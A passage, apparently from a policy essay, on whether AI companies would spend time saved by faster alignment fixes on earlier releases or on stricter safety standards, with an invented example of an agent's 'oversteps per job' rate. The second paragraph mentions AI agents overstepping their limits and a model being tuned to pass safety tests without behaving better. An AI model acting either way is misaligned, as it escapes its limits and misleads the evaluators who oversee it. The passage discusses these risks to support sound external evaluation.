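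How companies use faster alignment fixes will depend on what such an agreement requires. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted laboratories to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they had to, rather than delay for a fixed period. Under that rule, a faster fix allows an earlier release, as in the first row of the table. An agreed limit on capability would make companies more likely to use the time saved for safety, much as a cap does in models of risk compensation. However, it would also delay systems that were already safe enough.

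Companies could instead agree to raise the standard whenever fixes become easier. In the invented example, lowering the permitted rate of oversteps per job from 1% to 0.125% would still let the company release its agent a week earlier than before. Outside evaluators would have to check the rate with tests that the company hadn't used in training. Otherwise, a company under commercial pressure could meet the stricter standard by improving its model's test scores more than its behaviour.
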